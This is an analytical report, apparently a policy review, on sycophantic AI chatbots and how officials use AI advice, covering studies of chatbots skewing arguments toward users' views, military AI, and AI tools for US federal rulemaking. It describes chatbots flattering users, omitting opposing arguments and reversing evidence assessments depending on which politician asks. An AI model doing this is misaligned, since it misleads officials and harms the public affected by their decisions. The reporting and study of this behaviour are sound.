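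The extra sentence weakened the effect of the newer model, GPT-5.2, more than that of GPT-4o. GPT-5.2 narrowed the gap by 0.24 with the ordinary prompt but widened it by 0.03, which is close to zero, with the extra sentence. GPT-4o narrowed it by 0.18 with the ordinary prompt and by 0.09 with the extra sentence. A newer model that follows instructions better is presumably also better at following an instruction to flatter.

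Before publishing, Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. Of these, 85 percent correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, but 82.3 percent predicted that it would push people's choices apart. Only six researchers predicted what the study found, that the chatbot would bring choices closer together and that sycophancy would work against this.

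### The question about public policy

In the one task of the thirty that was about government, participants rated their support for a hypothetical policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10 percent inflation. No bonus depended on their rating. The chatbot could mention, for example, that inflation might hurt poorer people most, or that targeted support could protect them.

The ordinary chatbot did not measurably polarize people on this question. Of the thirty tasks, it seemed to polarize people only when they were pricing two bags of coffee. That result was borderline, and one such result in thirty tasks could be due to chance.

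The experiment is much weaker evidence that chatbots bring people together on policy. Each task had only about 500 decisions, split among three conditions. The researchers also grouped the policy question with seven others that raise moral or social concerns, such as how much society should spend to cure a disease. In these eight tasks, the gap narrowed by only 0.07 standard deviations. The margin of error runs from a narrowing of about 0.21 to a widening of about 0.07, so the true effect might be zero. In the other 22 tasks, the gap narrowed by 0.16, though the difference between the two groups of tasks could be due to chance.

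The question was also unusually neutral. It stated the benefit and the cost in one sentence and named no party or politician, whereas an official considering a real bill knows who sponsors and opposes it.

### How typical the chatbot was

The result would be a poor guide to the chatbots officials use if the experiment's ordinary chatbot were less sycophantic than most. To check, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages, one for each leaning on each task, to 54 other models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba and xAI. All 54 gave more arguments for the user's side than against it. About 65 percent were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot, and none was as sycophantic as the version with the extra sentence.

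The models released since 2024 show no clear trend in sycophancy. If the slight upward drift is real and continues, new models would take about ten years to reach the level of the sycophantic version. But sycophancy can also rise suddenly. OpenAI's April 2025 update changed ChatGPT's behavior within days, and such an episode would barely change an average over many models.

The comparison also covers only the first reply to a stranger. None of the 60 messages mentioned a party or an office. Fu and colleagues got much more one-sided answers when they gave models the user's politics and opinion. A chatbot with notes showing that it is helping a conservative senator may therefore behave more like the sycophantic version than the ordinary one. Nobody has measured the two on the same scale, so this is a guess.

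### One-sided facts matter more than praise

In their third experiment, with 1,183 people, Rathje and colleagues tested whether sycophantic chatbots change people's minds through the facts they present or through validation. Some chatbots gave one-sided facts about the topic, and others only agreed or disagreed without giving facts. The facts were mainly responsible for making people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the validation made the conversation more enjoyable.

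Similarly, Conlon and Schwardmann found that the share of arguments on the user's side predicted people's choices better than how much the chatbot agreed with them, and that flattering language predicted those choices least. Batista and Griffiths also tested a chatbot that praised players enthusiastically but had no instructions about which sequences to show. Of those players, 11.8 percent found the rule, compared with 5.9 percent of those who used the ordinary chatbot.

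So the missing arguments mislead the minister far more than the praise for his concern for tenants does, and they are much harder for him to notice. A chatbot that left out the praise but kept the four-to-one split would sound more trustworthy and mislead him about as much.

People's preference for agreement also has limits. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues and by Rathje and colleagues, participants preferred a chatbot that agreed with them to one that criticized or challenged them. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants compared two chatbots that both mostly agreed with them, and liked the more sycophantic one slightly less. They rated it 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the same chatbot again. Users seem to want a certain amount of agreement, and current models may already provide it.

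### Why the results differ

The main differences in design are easy to see side by side.

| Experiments | Agreeable chatbot compared with | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | A critical reply or chatbot | Feeling of being right, willingness to make amends |
| Rathje and colleagues | A challenging chatbot, a standard one, or a chat about pets | Political attitudes and certainty |
| Batista and Griffiths | Random examples of the true rule | Finding the rule, confidence |
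| Conlon and Schwardmann | No chatbot | Choices, mostly with a small bonus |

The choice of comparison group best explains why the studies' results differ. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the gap in choices was 0.18 standard deviations wider with the sycophantic chatbot than with the ordinary one. If they had compared only these two versions and left out the people without a chatbot, they would have reported that sycophancy polarizes people. That would have been true, but a reader might have wrongly concluded that people are better off without a chatbot for these tasks. The comparison group doesn't explain everything, because Rathje and colleagues had a control group that talked about pets and still found that flattery made attitudes more extreme.

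**Attitudes and choices.** People might feel surer without acting differently. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked participants how certain they were that the right answer lay on the side they had first leaned toward. The sycophantic chatbot widened the gap in certainty between the two groups by 0.12 standard deviations but did not widen the gap in their choices. This fits the results on political attitudes. The ordinary chatbot polarized neither measure, so the distinction between certainty and choices matters only when the chatbot is strongly sycophantic.

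Agreeable advice could matter a good deal in government even if it only makes officials more confident in policies they would have chosen anyway. A more confident official may skip the pilot study or stop listening to objections, and an experiment that records only the official's choice would show no effect.

People may think harder when more is at stake. The best evidence comes from Cheng and colleagues, who found that flattering replies had about half to two-thirds as much effect on people's sense of being right in real conflicts as in imagined ones. But participants in the real conflicts also had a live conversation instead of reading a single reply, and they knew the whole story, so higher stakes may not explain the smaller effect. Conlon and Schwardmann paid bonuses, but these were too small to show much about how people would make a decision that affects millions of tenants.

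Agreement might do more harm on questions that touch a person's politics or self-image. But a standard chatbot did not make people more extreme about gun control and abortion, which suggests that identity is not enough on its own. Identity may still make people more receptive to a strongly one-sided chatbot. The weaker effect in the moral tasks suggests this, and Conlon and Schwardmann say their result may not hold where identity or ego is involved.

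Almost all of these results come from a single sitting. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had up to seven conversations within about an hour, and the chatbot brought their choices together as much in the last five tasks as in the first five. Each task was new, so participants did not revisit the same opinion repeatedly, whereas Chandra and colleagues' simulated users do so for 100 rounds. People who personally used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than people who used it less (0.26 against 0.10). This is mildly encouraging, but frequent users may differ from others in many ways.

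Cheng and colleagues cite Glickman and Sharot's *How human-AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2025) to support the view that AI can entrench people's biases over time, especially because people don't realize how much it can influence them. Conlon and Schwardmann's main measure is the gap between the two groups, so it would miss a bias that everyone absorbed equally.

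In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report five studies with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. Sycophantic AI gave users immediate emotional support, but it also changed how they approached their closest relationships, and dealing with other people began to feel like more work. The studies are about friends and family, but if something similar happened in a ministry, a chatbot could do harm by making the official who raises objections seem tiresome, even if it didn't change the minister's mind about anything.

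The two experiments also differ in what the chatbot could add. In the number game, an agreeable chatbot could only supply more examples of the player's own guess. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, even a biased chatbot could work out a payoff or mention a cost that the person had missed. People became more confident with the ordinary chatbot in both experiments, but they became more accurate only in the second. A junior aide who knows little about housing may therefore gain from a chatbot that slightly favors her view. An expert who has heard all the arguments has less to learn from it and may get only encouragement.

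### How a minister differs from a participant

None of these experiments studied politicians, and a minister's situation differs from a participant's in several ways that could change the result.

A minister has usually committed himself to a position in public. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants only clicked a button to show which way they leaned, and could change their minds a few minutes later without consequence. A minister who drops a rent cap after promising it to voters has to explain himself on television, so arguments against the cap are less useful to him than to an undecided person, even if a chatbot supplies them. The researchers recorded which way participants leaned but not how strongly, so we can't check whether the most convinced participants responded differently.

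A minister chooses what to ask a chatbot, whereas people in the experiment were given a ready-made first message with a fair summary of the problem, and about 86 percent sent it unchanged. Justin Fox wrote his own question about the humanities grants, and it left almost no room for an answer he didn't want. A minister can also ask again until he likes the reply, or ask only for arguments to use in a speech. If he never asks for an assessment, the chatbot can't bring his views closer to those of his opponents.

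The participants mostly lived with the results of their own choices, and some learned from their bonus whether they had been right. The consequences of a rent cap fall on tenants and landlords over years, and the minister may have left office before anyone can judge it. He therefore gets little of the feedback that might teach him to distrust a flattering adviser.

The experiments also end when one person has decided, and no experiment has followed a chatbot's answer through an office. In a ministry, the answer goes into a briefing, and staff who know what the minister wants may remove the one argument against the cap before he sees it. They may also add the arguments that the chatbot left out.

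The most important difference is that people in Conlon and Schwardmann's control group decided alone, whereas a minister without a chatbot still has a department. A sycophantic chatbot that knows some economics is probably better than no adviser, and in the experiment it improved people's decisions. If it answers questions that nobody would otherwise have looked into, the experiment suggests that the minister gains. But he could lose if it replaces the economist who would have told him that the cap reduces building.

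## How public officials treat automated advice

A department can correct a chatbot's flattery only if its staff treat the answers sensibly. They might follow automated advice when it is wrong, ignore it when it is right, or accept it only when they already agree. In experiments, Dutch police officers and future US Army officers rarely followed a machine blindly, and the police were more willing to follow advice that matched their own judgment. These experiments tested software that only gives a verdict, so the results could be different for a chatbot, which also gives reasons and answers objections.

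### Friend or enemy

People have died both when armed forces distrusted machines and when they trusted them. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In 2003, errors by the Patriot missile system contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn partly blame the established practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

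Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a plane was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly chose whether the recommendation was right.

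People who knew the least about AI changed their answers about 20 percent of the time after receiving its advice. This rose to 25 percent among people with a middling background in AI and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If the pattern holds in government, officials with some background in AI may be the most easily swayed by its advice.

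The differences are modest, however, and changing an answer is not always a mistake, since half the recommendations were right. The sample also included few real experts, as only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. To measure automation bias, they used the easier rounds, where a careful participant could work out the right answer from the picture. When the AI gave wrong advice in these rounds, the cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8 percent of the time, compared with about 18 percent for the young civilians. These figures are adjusted for age, sex, practice results, and knowledge and opinions of AI.

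The cadets also considered how good the advice was likely to be. They changed their answers almost twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing. The civilians responded about equally to both descriptions. Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made little difference to the cadets.

Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' better judgment, though they acknowledge they can't prove it. Skill at the task is another plausible explanation. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 percent of the planes correctly and the civilians only 52 percent, about what guessing would produce. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for practice results, but five practice planes are a crude measure of skill. They also surveyed the civilians in 2022,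 three years before the cadets. Once they accounted for whether a person was a cadet, knowing more about AI had no detectable effect.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of the rounds, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than blind trust. That number is probably far too high. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and the adviser was an AI in four of the nine possible conditions, so we would expect about 524 rounds with AI advice. The analysis contains 516, so it seems to include even the rounds in which the AI was right and agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept his correct answer in such a round would count as having rejected the advice.

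Unlike a minister who has a reason to want his rent cap to work, participants in these experiments had no reason to want the plane to be hostile. The aircraft task can therefore measure automation bias, but it is a poor test of selective adherence.

### Advice that matches an official's own view

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested both biases in three Dutch experiments, published in 2023. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias.

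In the second experiment, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a minority that people stereotype negatively. This pattern, called selective adherence, was about as strong when the prediction came from a human expert as when it came from an algorithm.

Only the third experiment used civil servants. They showed no automation bias either, and they did not show the selective adherence seen in the second experiment. The researchers ran this experiment shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of cheating on childcare benefits, partly because they relied on a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination, which may explain the difference. The earlier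 result may also have been due to chance, or may apply to the public but not to officials.

*‘Just like I thought’* studied how Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers showed a different kind of selective adherence, trusting and following recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on their trust.

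An officer who relies on intuition may catch a faulty recommendation, but doing so also limits how much good software can help him. In an invented example, an officer has to choose between two streets to patrol. His first choice is right 70 percent of the time, and the software, whose errors are unrelated to his, is right 90 percent of the time. If he always followed the software, he would be right 90 percent of the time. If he follows it only when it recommends the street he has already chosen, he stays at 70 percent, because it never changes his choice. If he also follows the software in one out of five disagreements, he reaches only 74 percent.

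Predictive policing software makes its recommendation without information about which street the officer prefers. A sycophantic chatbot with that information would recommend a different street less often, so he would have even fewer chances to correct a mistake.

### Software that can argue

A chatbot might still persuade people whom a score alone would not. In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Jillian Fisher and colleagues had American Democrats and Republicans talk to a chatbot with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no deliberate slant. Participants gave their opinions on little-known political topics and, in a separate task, played a mayor dividing money among public services. Their opinions and budgets moved toward the chatbot's slant, even when it was the opposite of their own party's.

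The liberal chatbot influenced the Republicans even though its advice didn't suit their views, perhaps because they had few settled opinions on such obscure topics. An official who has worked on housing for twenty years would probably be harder to sway, but a new legislator who has to vote on forty subjects may be much like the participants. A chatbot's fixed slant could therefore influence officials on unfamiliar subjects, even if they would notice and resist it in their own field. Participants who knew more about AI seemed slightly less affected, though the relationship was weak.

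Kwik's *Digital Yes-Men* (2025) considers military software that produces arguments and is also sycophantic. Suppose a staff officer believes that a convoy is carrying ammunition and asks a chatbot whether the surveillance reports support this. A sycophantic answer might describe the convoy's covered trucks at length and omit its school bus. Kwik argues that sycophancy does immediate damage by reinforcing officers' biases. Over time, he thinks, it also leads the whole organization to trust the software too much. This could happen if every officer who tried the chatbot gave it a good review because it agreed with them.

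Kwik recommends changing the models and training the people who use them. He considers the training necessary because developers can't remove sycophancy completely. His argument is theoretical, and he offers it as a starting point for more detailed research. In experiments on the public, agreeable chatbots often made people surer of themselves, which makes the first part of his argument plausible. It is still conjecture that a whole army would come to trust such software too much.

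Armed forces are adopting chatbots. The Dutch army is developing one called DefGPT to help its operators in wartime, according to the Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men*. In the United States, Anthropic learned only after the January 3 raid into Venezuela that the military had used its tools to plan it, according to Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026). An official at an AI company said their chief worry was that the company had not validated the model for compiling target lists. The company also could not tell how the military was using its tools, so it could hardly check whether the model agreed too readily with the planners.

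Military software can also reduce the number of people who might object. Kahn and colleagues describe how twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using a targeting system called Maven, performed about as well as an Iraq War targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. Some of those 2,000 handled information that the twenty now receive already processed, though many would never have questioned a target.

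### What European officials type

The main gap in this evidence is what officials ask chatbots. In *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, Oliver Marsh (2026) tried to find out for Germany, Switzerland and the UK. Marsh used to work in the British government and now leads technology research at AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns for accountable AI. He read official guidance and public registers of government AI tools, and filed freedom of information requests. He and his colleague Michele Loi also tested language models with prompts that officials might write.

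The registers list the tools governments have but not how the tools affect decisions. The British government's assistant, Redbox, had over 6,000 users in the summer of 2025 and handled 30,000 messages a week, or about five per user, which suggests that many civil servants used it only occasionally. By October the government was winding it down, partly because many departments could now use Microsoft's Copilot Chat for free.

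The requests for prompts produced very little. The magazine *New Scientist* had obtained seven simple questions that a British minister had put to ChatGPT, but the UK government rejected later requests for broader lists as "vexatious." Germany's digital ministry told AlgorithmWatch that its minister, Karsten Wildberger, had not used chatbots in his official role. Yet Wildberger had told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day using them to structure his thoughts. He gives the chatbot his rough ideas, asks it to organize them and add two or three more, thinks about the result, and repeats this four or five times.

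The two statements contradict each other unless a digital minister's thinking is not part of his official work. The ministry's answer also shows that freedom of information laws can miss a minister's most influential conversations with a chatbot, because a government can treat them as private.

Marsh and Loi had no real prompts, so they wrote their own following official guidance, which often recommends adding context such as the name of the minister being briefed. This is sensible advice for getting the format right, but it also gives the chatbot information it could use to please the minister.

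In one test, a policy analyst asked a chatbot for replies to two emails about regulating AI. The office of Saskia Esken, a center-left politician, supported strong rules because it worried that large companies would otherwise entrench their power. The office of Friedrich Merz, the center-right chancellor, worried that sweeping rules would favor companies that can afford lawyers. Each office wanted to acknowledge uncertainty and asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The chatbot wrote to Esken's office that the evidence favored strong regulation and to Merz's office that it favored caution, both times with medium confidence.

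Marsh attributes the reversal to the change of politician, but the two emails also express opposite opinions. Unlike the work by Fu and colleagues, the test therefore can't separate the effect of party from the effect of opinion. The analyst's prompt also told the chatbot to be "maximally helpful to this recipient," which encourages it to tailor its answer, though tailoring shouldn't change its conclusion about which side the evidence favors.

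Another test changed only the stated source of an argument for nuclear power in Switzerland. The chatbot rated the argument's strength at 0.78 out of 1 when the source was an economics institute at ETH Zurich, a leading university. The rating fell to 0.58 when the source was the Swiss Energy Foundation, because the chatbot judged it highly implausible that a group with a record of opposing nuclear power would say this. That doubt about the quotation may have been justified, but the task was to rate the argument. Many people would instead conclude that an argument must be good if it has convinced an opponent.

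A civil servant who cites an unexpected ally to strengthen a briefing could find that the chatbot gives the argument less weight. This fault is not sycophancy, since it doesn't depend on the user's views, and officials might not think to check for it.

Marsh calls the inquiry preliminary and the tests small. Language models did some of the grading, and people inspected only some of the answers. Similar changes to other prompts had no such effect, and in some cases the chatbot recognized that it was being asked to support a presumption. The tests show that the kind of context officials add can reverse an assessment of evidence, but they don't measure how often this happens in a ministry.

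### Yes-men before chatbots

Human advisers also tell ministers what they want to hear. The economist Canice Prendergast explained one reason in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993). A manager pays an employee to find something out, such as how much a rent cap would reduce building. The manager can't observe the true answer when he decides what to pay, so he judges the report by how close it comes to his own impression. An employee who has some idea of that impression earns more by moving his report toward it. This happens even if the manager wants the truth.

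A simplified version of the model shows how far the report moves. Suppose the employee's own research gives the answer *w*, and his guess at the manager's impression is *g*. If he wants to come as close as possible to the manager's impression, his best report is

report = (1 − *k*) × *w* + *k* × *g*, where *k* = (V*w* + V*m*) / (V*w* + V*m* + V*g*).

Here V*w*, V*m* and V*g* are the average squared errors of the employee's research, the manager's impression and the employee's guess at that impression. The formula assumes that the errors are independent and that neither person knew anything about the answer beforehand.

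Suppose the employee estimates from his research that the cap would reduce building by 10 percent, and he guesses that the manager expects 2 percent. If V*g* is as large as the other two errors together, *k* is one half and he reports 6 percent. If the manager has announced his opinion, V*g* is zero and *k* is 1, so the employee reports 2 percent regardless of his own research. Under the formula, an employee also conforms more if he is less sure of his own work, because a larger V*w* raises *k*.

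The manager could remove the employee's reason to conform by paying the same salary whatever the report says, but the employee would then have less reason to work hard on the question. Prendergast argues that an employer has to give up some honesty to get more effort. Secure civil service jobs favor honesty, because a minister can't easily punish an official for bad news.

A chatbot trained on human preferences is in a similar position to Prendergast's employee, because raters who can't check a policy answer may reward agreement with their own views. The problem is smaller for both when someone can check the answer later. For example, an agency can compare a forecast of this year's soybean yield with the actual harvest and reward accuracy.

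A chatbot is worse than a human adviser if the minister reveals his opinion in the prompt. An aide may have to guess his opinion from a remark in a meeting, which leaves V*g* fairly large, but typing "I'm planning a 3 percent cap" reduces it almost to zero. The chatbot is also worse if it advises everyone, because officials who ask it about the minister's plan may all miss the same drawback, and their agreement will look like a consensus. Ten human aides who all want to please the minister have still read different reports and worked in different places, so one of them may mention a drawback that the others left out.

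Human advisers can also put their objections in writing, raise them with colleagues or resign when a minister ignores their advice. Michael McDonald's email to DOGE about the humanities grants did not change its decision, but it later helped the grantees win in court.

A chatbot has an advantage over a minister's aides if he keeps his opinion to himself. An aide who heard him promise a rent cap on television can't forget it, whereas a chatbot with no stored notes on him starts each new conversation with no record of his views. He can ask about the cap as a supporter in one conversation and as an opponent in another, then compare the answers, which is a test he can't run on his own staff. A chatbot also has no job to lose if he asks it to attack his plan, although its criticisms may be less specific than those of someone who has run a housing program.

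Whether a chatbot improves on human advice therefore depends partly on how secure the human advisers feel. A political appointee whom the minister can dismiss at will has much the same reason as Prendergast's employee to report what superiors already believe, so a neutral question to a chatbot might get a franker answer. A career economist with a secure job has less reason to conform. The US layoffs of 2025 may have given career staff more reason to conform by making them fear for their jobs.

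## AI in the writing of federal regulations

Several steps in writing a federal regulation exist to bring the agency information its leaders may not want to hear. These steps let other people object to a bad proposal even if career officials keep quiet because they fear for their jobs. Agencies now use AI at many of these steps, or plan to.

### How an agency makes a rule

An agency can regulate only to carry out laws that Congress has passed, as Campaign Legal Center's *Holding Our Government Accountable Through Regulatory Comments* explains. The agency therefore starts by working out what the law allows and what the evidence shows. In the earlier example of longer rest hours for truck drivers, staff would look at crash records, sleep research and the cost to trucking companies.

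Next, they draft the proposal. It contains a preamble that gives the agency's reasons and the text that would enter the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of rules in force. The agency's lawyers and economists check the draft. The more important drafts then go to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a part of OMB that also asks other departments for objections.

In the next step, notice and comment, the Administrative Procedure Act lets people submit "written data, views, or arguments," as quoted in Student Defense's *Complaint* (2025). The agency then withdraws the proposal or issues a final rule with a statement of the rule's basis and purpose. People harmed by the rule can sue, and a court can strike it down as "arbitrary" or "capricious" if, for example, the agency ignored a serious objection.

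Comments on a proposed rule matter for the information they contain rather than for their number. If a rule would require truck drivers to take longer breaks, a letter from one haulage firm pointing out that a busy interstate has nowhere for them to park may be more useful than a thousand letters that simply praise the rule.

### Deciding what to regulate and what to repeal

AI can bring in unwelcome information at the first step of rulemaking. According to Skerry's memo for the consumer group Public Citizen, *Don't Believe the Hype* (2026), the Food and Drug Administration used AI in 2016 to analyze reports of drug side effects and found links between drugs and harms that nobody had noticed. Skerry is unimpressed because she thinks agencies already know what needs regulating but are stopped by corporate and political opposition. That may be true of well-known hazards, but agencies can't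 already know about a side effect that nobody has noticed.

Agencies can also use AI to review existing rules. In a 2023 report, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that advises the others on procedure, considered its use to identify outdated or redundant rules, typing errors and wrong cross-references. A person can check many of these results quickly. For example, if the software flags a reference to a section that no longer exists, a lawyer can look it up in a minute.

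Ohio has used an AI tool to trim its state code. Senator Jon Husted, who wrote a bill to give the federal government a similar tool, estimates that Ohio's saves $44 million and 58,000 hours of work over a decade (Government Executive, 2025). Those hours equal about three full-time jobs over the decade, a useful but modest saving.

A presentation dated July 1, 2025, which The Washington Post obtained, described a "DOGE AI Deregulation Decision Tool" that would review about 200,000 federal regulations and identify those that the law no longer required. DOGE expected to find about 100,000 to cut and wanted half of all the rules gone by the first anniversary of the president's inauguration, according to the excerpt of the Post's article in Public Citizen's *WaPo*. To meet that deadline, agencies would have had to remove about 690 rules every working day.

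*Trump team eyes deep reg cuts with help from AI*, in E&E News, quotes a DOGE presentation as saying that "50% of all federal regulations can be eliminated." DOGE can't have learned this from the AI tool, because the tool had not yet processed most of the rules. An official who already believes that half the rules must be eliminated has a reason to accept a doubtful recommendation from the tool to cut a rule.

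Asking the tool only whether a law required each rule was also too narrow. Congress often sets a goal and lets the agency choose the means, so a rule can be valuable even if no law requires it. For example, a law might tell the housing department to keep subsidized apartments safe, and the department might then require smoke alarms in bedrooms. A tool that checks only whether the law requires those alarms could list the rule for repeal even if it read the law and the rule correctly.

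By July, the tool had produced decisions on 1,083 sections of the rules of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in under two weeks, according to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, which relays the Post's article. The Daily Beast was probably wrong to write that DOGE had "deleted" these regulations, since an agency normally has to propose a repeal and take comments first. An employee at one agency that tested the tool said it had made several errors, but nobody has published an error rate. In its headline, TechSpot says that the tool misreads law, a serious fault in software that has to determine what the law requires.

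James Goodwin and Arvind Salem of the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, describe what is apparently the same tool in *FAR from the APA*, a post on the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s Notice & Comment blog. They call it SweetREX, after its creator, a third-year economics student, and write that it runs mainly on Google's Gemini. Staff had to presume its recommendations were correct and justify any disagreement in writing.

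This made agreeing much easier than objecting. If the tool were wrong about one in ten of the 1,083 sections, and each objection took an hour to write, one person would need nearly three working weeks to write them all. The army cadets and Dutch civil servants in the experiments on automated advice could reject a bad recommendation without writing a memo, so their good judgment may not carry over to HUD.

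### Drafting with Gemini

In December 2025, more than 100 employees of the Department of Transportation attended a demonstration of how Gemini could write regulations. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, revealed the department's plan to use Gemini this way in January 2026, using department records and interviews with six employees. The presenter took a topic from the audience and typed keywords into Gemini, which produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking. One employee recalled that the document seemed to lack the actual rule, the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

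The presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing rules. One employee recalled that he also described most of the content of preambles as "word salad." But the agency has to use the preamble to explain its decisions, for example why it chose eleven hours of rest over ten, and, in the final rule, why it rejected an objection. Trucking companies need those reasons to argue with the agency, and judges need them to decide whether it acted reasonably.

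At a meeting in January, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said he wanted rules to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. He said that getting the draft from Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. He told colleagues that the department didn't need a perfect rule or "even a very good rule." According to the meeting notes, he said, "We want good enough," and added, "We're flooding the zone."

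A lower standard is reasonable for some rules, such as one that corrects an address on a form. But the department also regulates aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals. Mike Horton, its former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having "a high school intern" write the rules and warned that people would get hurt.

Three people at the demonstration said the presenter showed little concern about invented facts, because staff would catch them. One employee concluded that their job would be "to proofread this machine product." Staff who only proofread may miss problems they would have found while writing. Suppose a rule writer wants to cite a crash study in support of longer rest hours, opens it and finds that it covered only bus drivers. She changes the sentence, and perhaps the rule. If Gemini writes the sentence, she sees a well-written claim with a real citation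 and learns about the bus drivers only if she opens the study. She may have less time to do that now, because the department has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers.

Sycophancy is hard to recognize in a draft like this because an official who asks for a notice proposing eleven hours of rest should get text that supports eleven hours. But if nobody has first considered whether eleven hours is a good idea, the preamble will give the false impression that the question was examined.

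Under the plan, officials would still choose the subject and could reject the draft, so the claim in a Tech Policy Press critique that the models would "do the deciding" goes beyond the evidence. But unless somebody has already decided details such as which drivers are exempt and when the rule takes effect, those details will default to whatever the 20-minute draft contains.

The plan may also be less significant than it sounds. Zerzan called the department "the point of the spear" of a federal effort, but four senior technology officials in the administration told ProPublica they knew of no plan to use AI in rulemaking at other agencies. One of them thought it was "very much a marketing thing."

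### Work that a person can check

Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, suggests deciding which tasks to give a language model by thinking of it as a junior employee whose work can be very good but always needs checking. The comparison appears in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026), an essay on the website of the *Harvard Journal on Legislation*.

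He begins with three properties of the models. They sound confident whether or not they are right, and their answers can vary randomly from one attempt to the next. They are good at explaining widely discussed subjects, such as a famous legal doctrine, but may do badly on a specific fact unless someone gives them the document that contains it. They also generally follow instructions, which makes them useful but prone to sycophancy and easy to lead with a slanted prompt.

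Ascher connects this last property with what some people call contextual drift. In a long conversation, a model may come to treat the user's premise as fact. An official might say in her first message that trucking companies can easily absorb the cost of longer breaks, and twenty messages later the draft's section on costs might assume this is true.

A model will also probably supply weak but arguable legal reasons if asked. Ascher, a lawyer who says he has no technical training, reports that in an informal trial, Claude Sonnet 4.6 generally declined to make objectively wrong legal arguments with a system prompt telling it to be candid. This offers little reassurance, because an agency can still use weak arguments to defend a legally doubtful rule.

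His most useful principle is that agencies should not use a model for tasks where checking the answer takes as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can check whether a rule fits one court decision by reading the decision. But to check a model's answer that the rule fits all relevant decisions, she has to find them all.

By this standard, agencies can use language models to summarize research, explain competing views, argue against a proposal and improve prose, if staff have time to review the results. Ascher would stop agencies from generating more text than their staff can evaluate. The Department of Transportation may be moving in the opposite direction. *The Live, Dangerous, Lopsided Experiment of AI in Government* (Revolving Door Project, 2026) reports that the department has called human workers a "limiting factor" and is considering whether some AI decisions need no human oversight.

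To reduce sycophancy, Ascher proposes that models raise substantial objections before reaching a conclusion and that reviewers see the prompts as well as the output. A supervisor who sees that the prompt was "justify eleven hours" will read the justification more skeptically.

He also recommends asking the same question several times, since agreement between the answers should increase confidence. Repeating the question can expose random errors, because a model that invents a crash study will probably invent a different one the next time. It won't expose sycophancy unless the official also reverses the opinion in her prompt.

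Ascher admits that no prompt can stop staff under pressure from steering a model toward the conclusion their superiors want. He adds that senior officials have always faced similar risks when they delegate to subordinates. That is true, but a model can produce a hundred pages in 20 minutes, much faster than a subordinate can.

### Sorting the public's comments

It is less clear whether using AI to read comments passes Ascher's test, but agencies already do it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a tool that classifies each commenter as supporting, opposing or neutral on a proposed rule, and the Department of Transportation uses AI to categorize comments and detect their sentiment, according to the Bloomberg report quoted in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

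The case for these tools is strong. One person reading 10,000 comments at five minutes each would need about 21 working weeks. A tired reader might well skim past the sentence about the missing truck parking on page 40 of a trade association's letter. A language model can go through every page and flag that sentence for an expert.

But sorting by sentiment is a poor way to find it. If the association supports the rule overall, the software may correctly file its letter under "support," along with hundreds of short notes of approval, and nobody will read about the parking. A better tool would list the separate factual claims and objections in each comment, whichever side the writer is on.

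At a discussion summarized in GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Summary*, one participant proposed that AI should process public comments and people should judge their substance. This is sensible, but the two tasks are hard to separate because the processing determines what people see. Leaving a parking problem raised in the comments out of a summary, for example, amounts to judging it unimportant.

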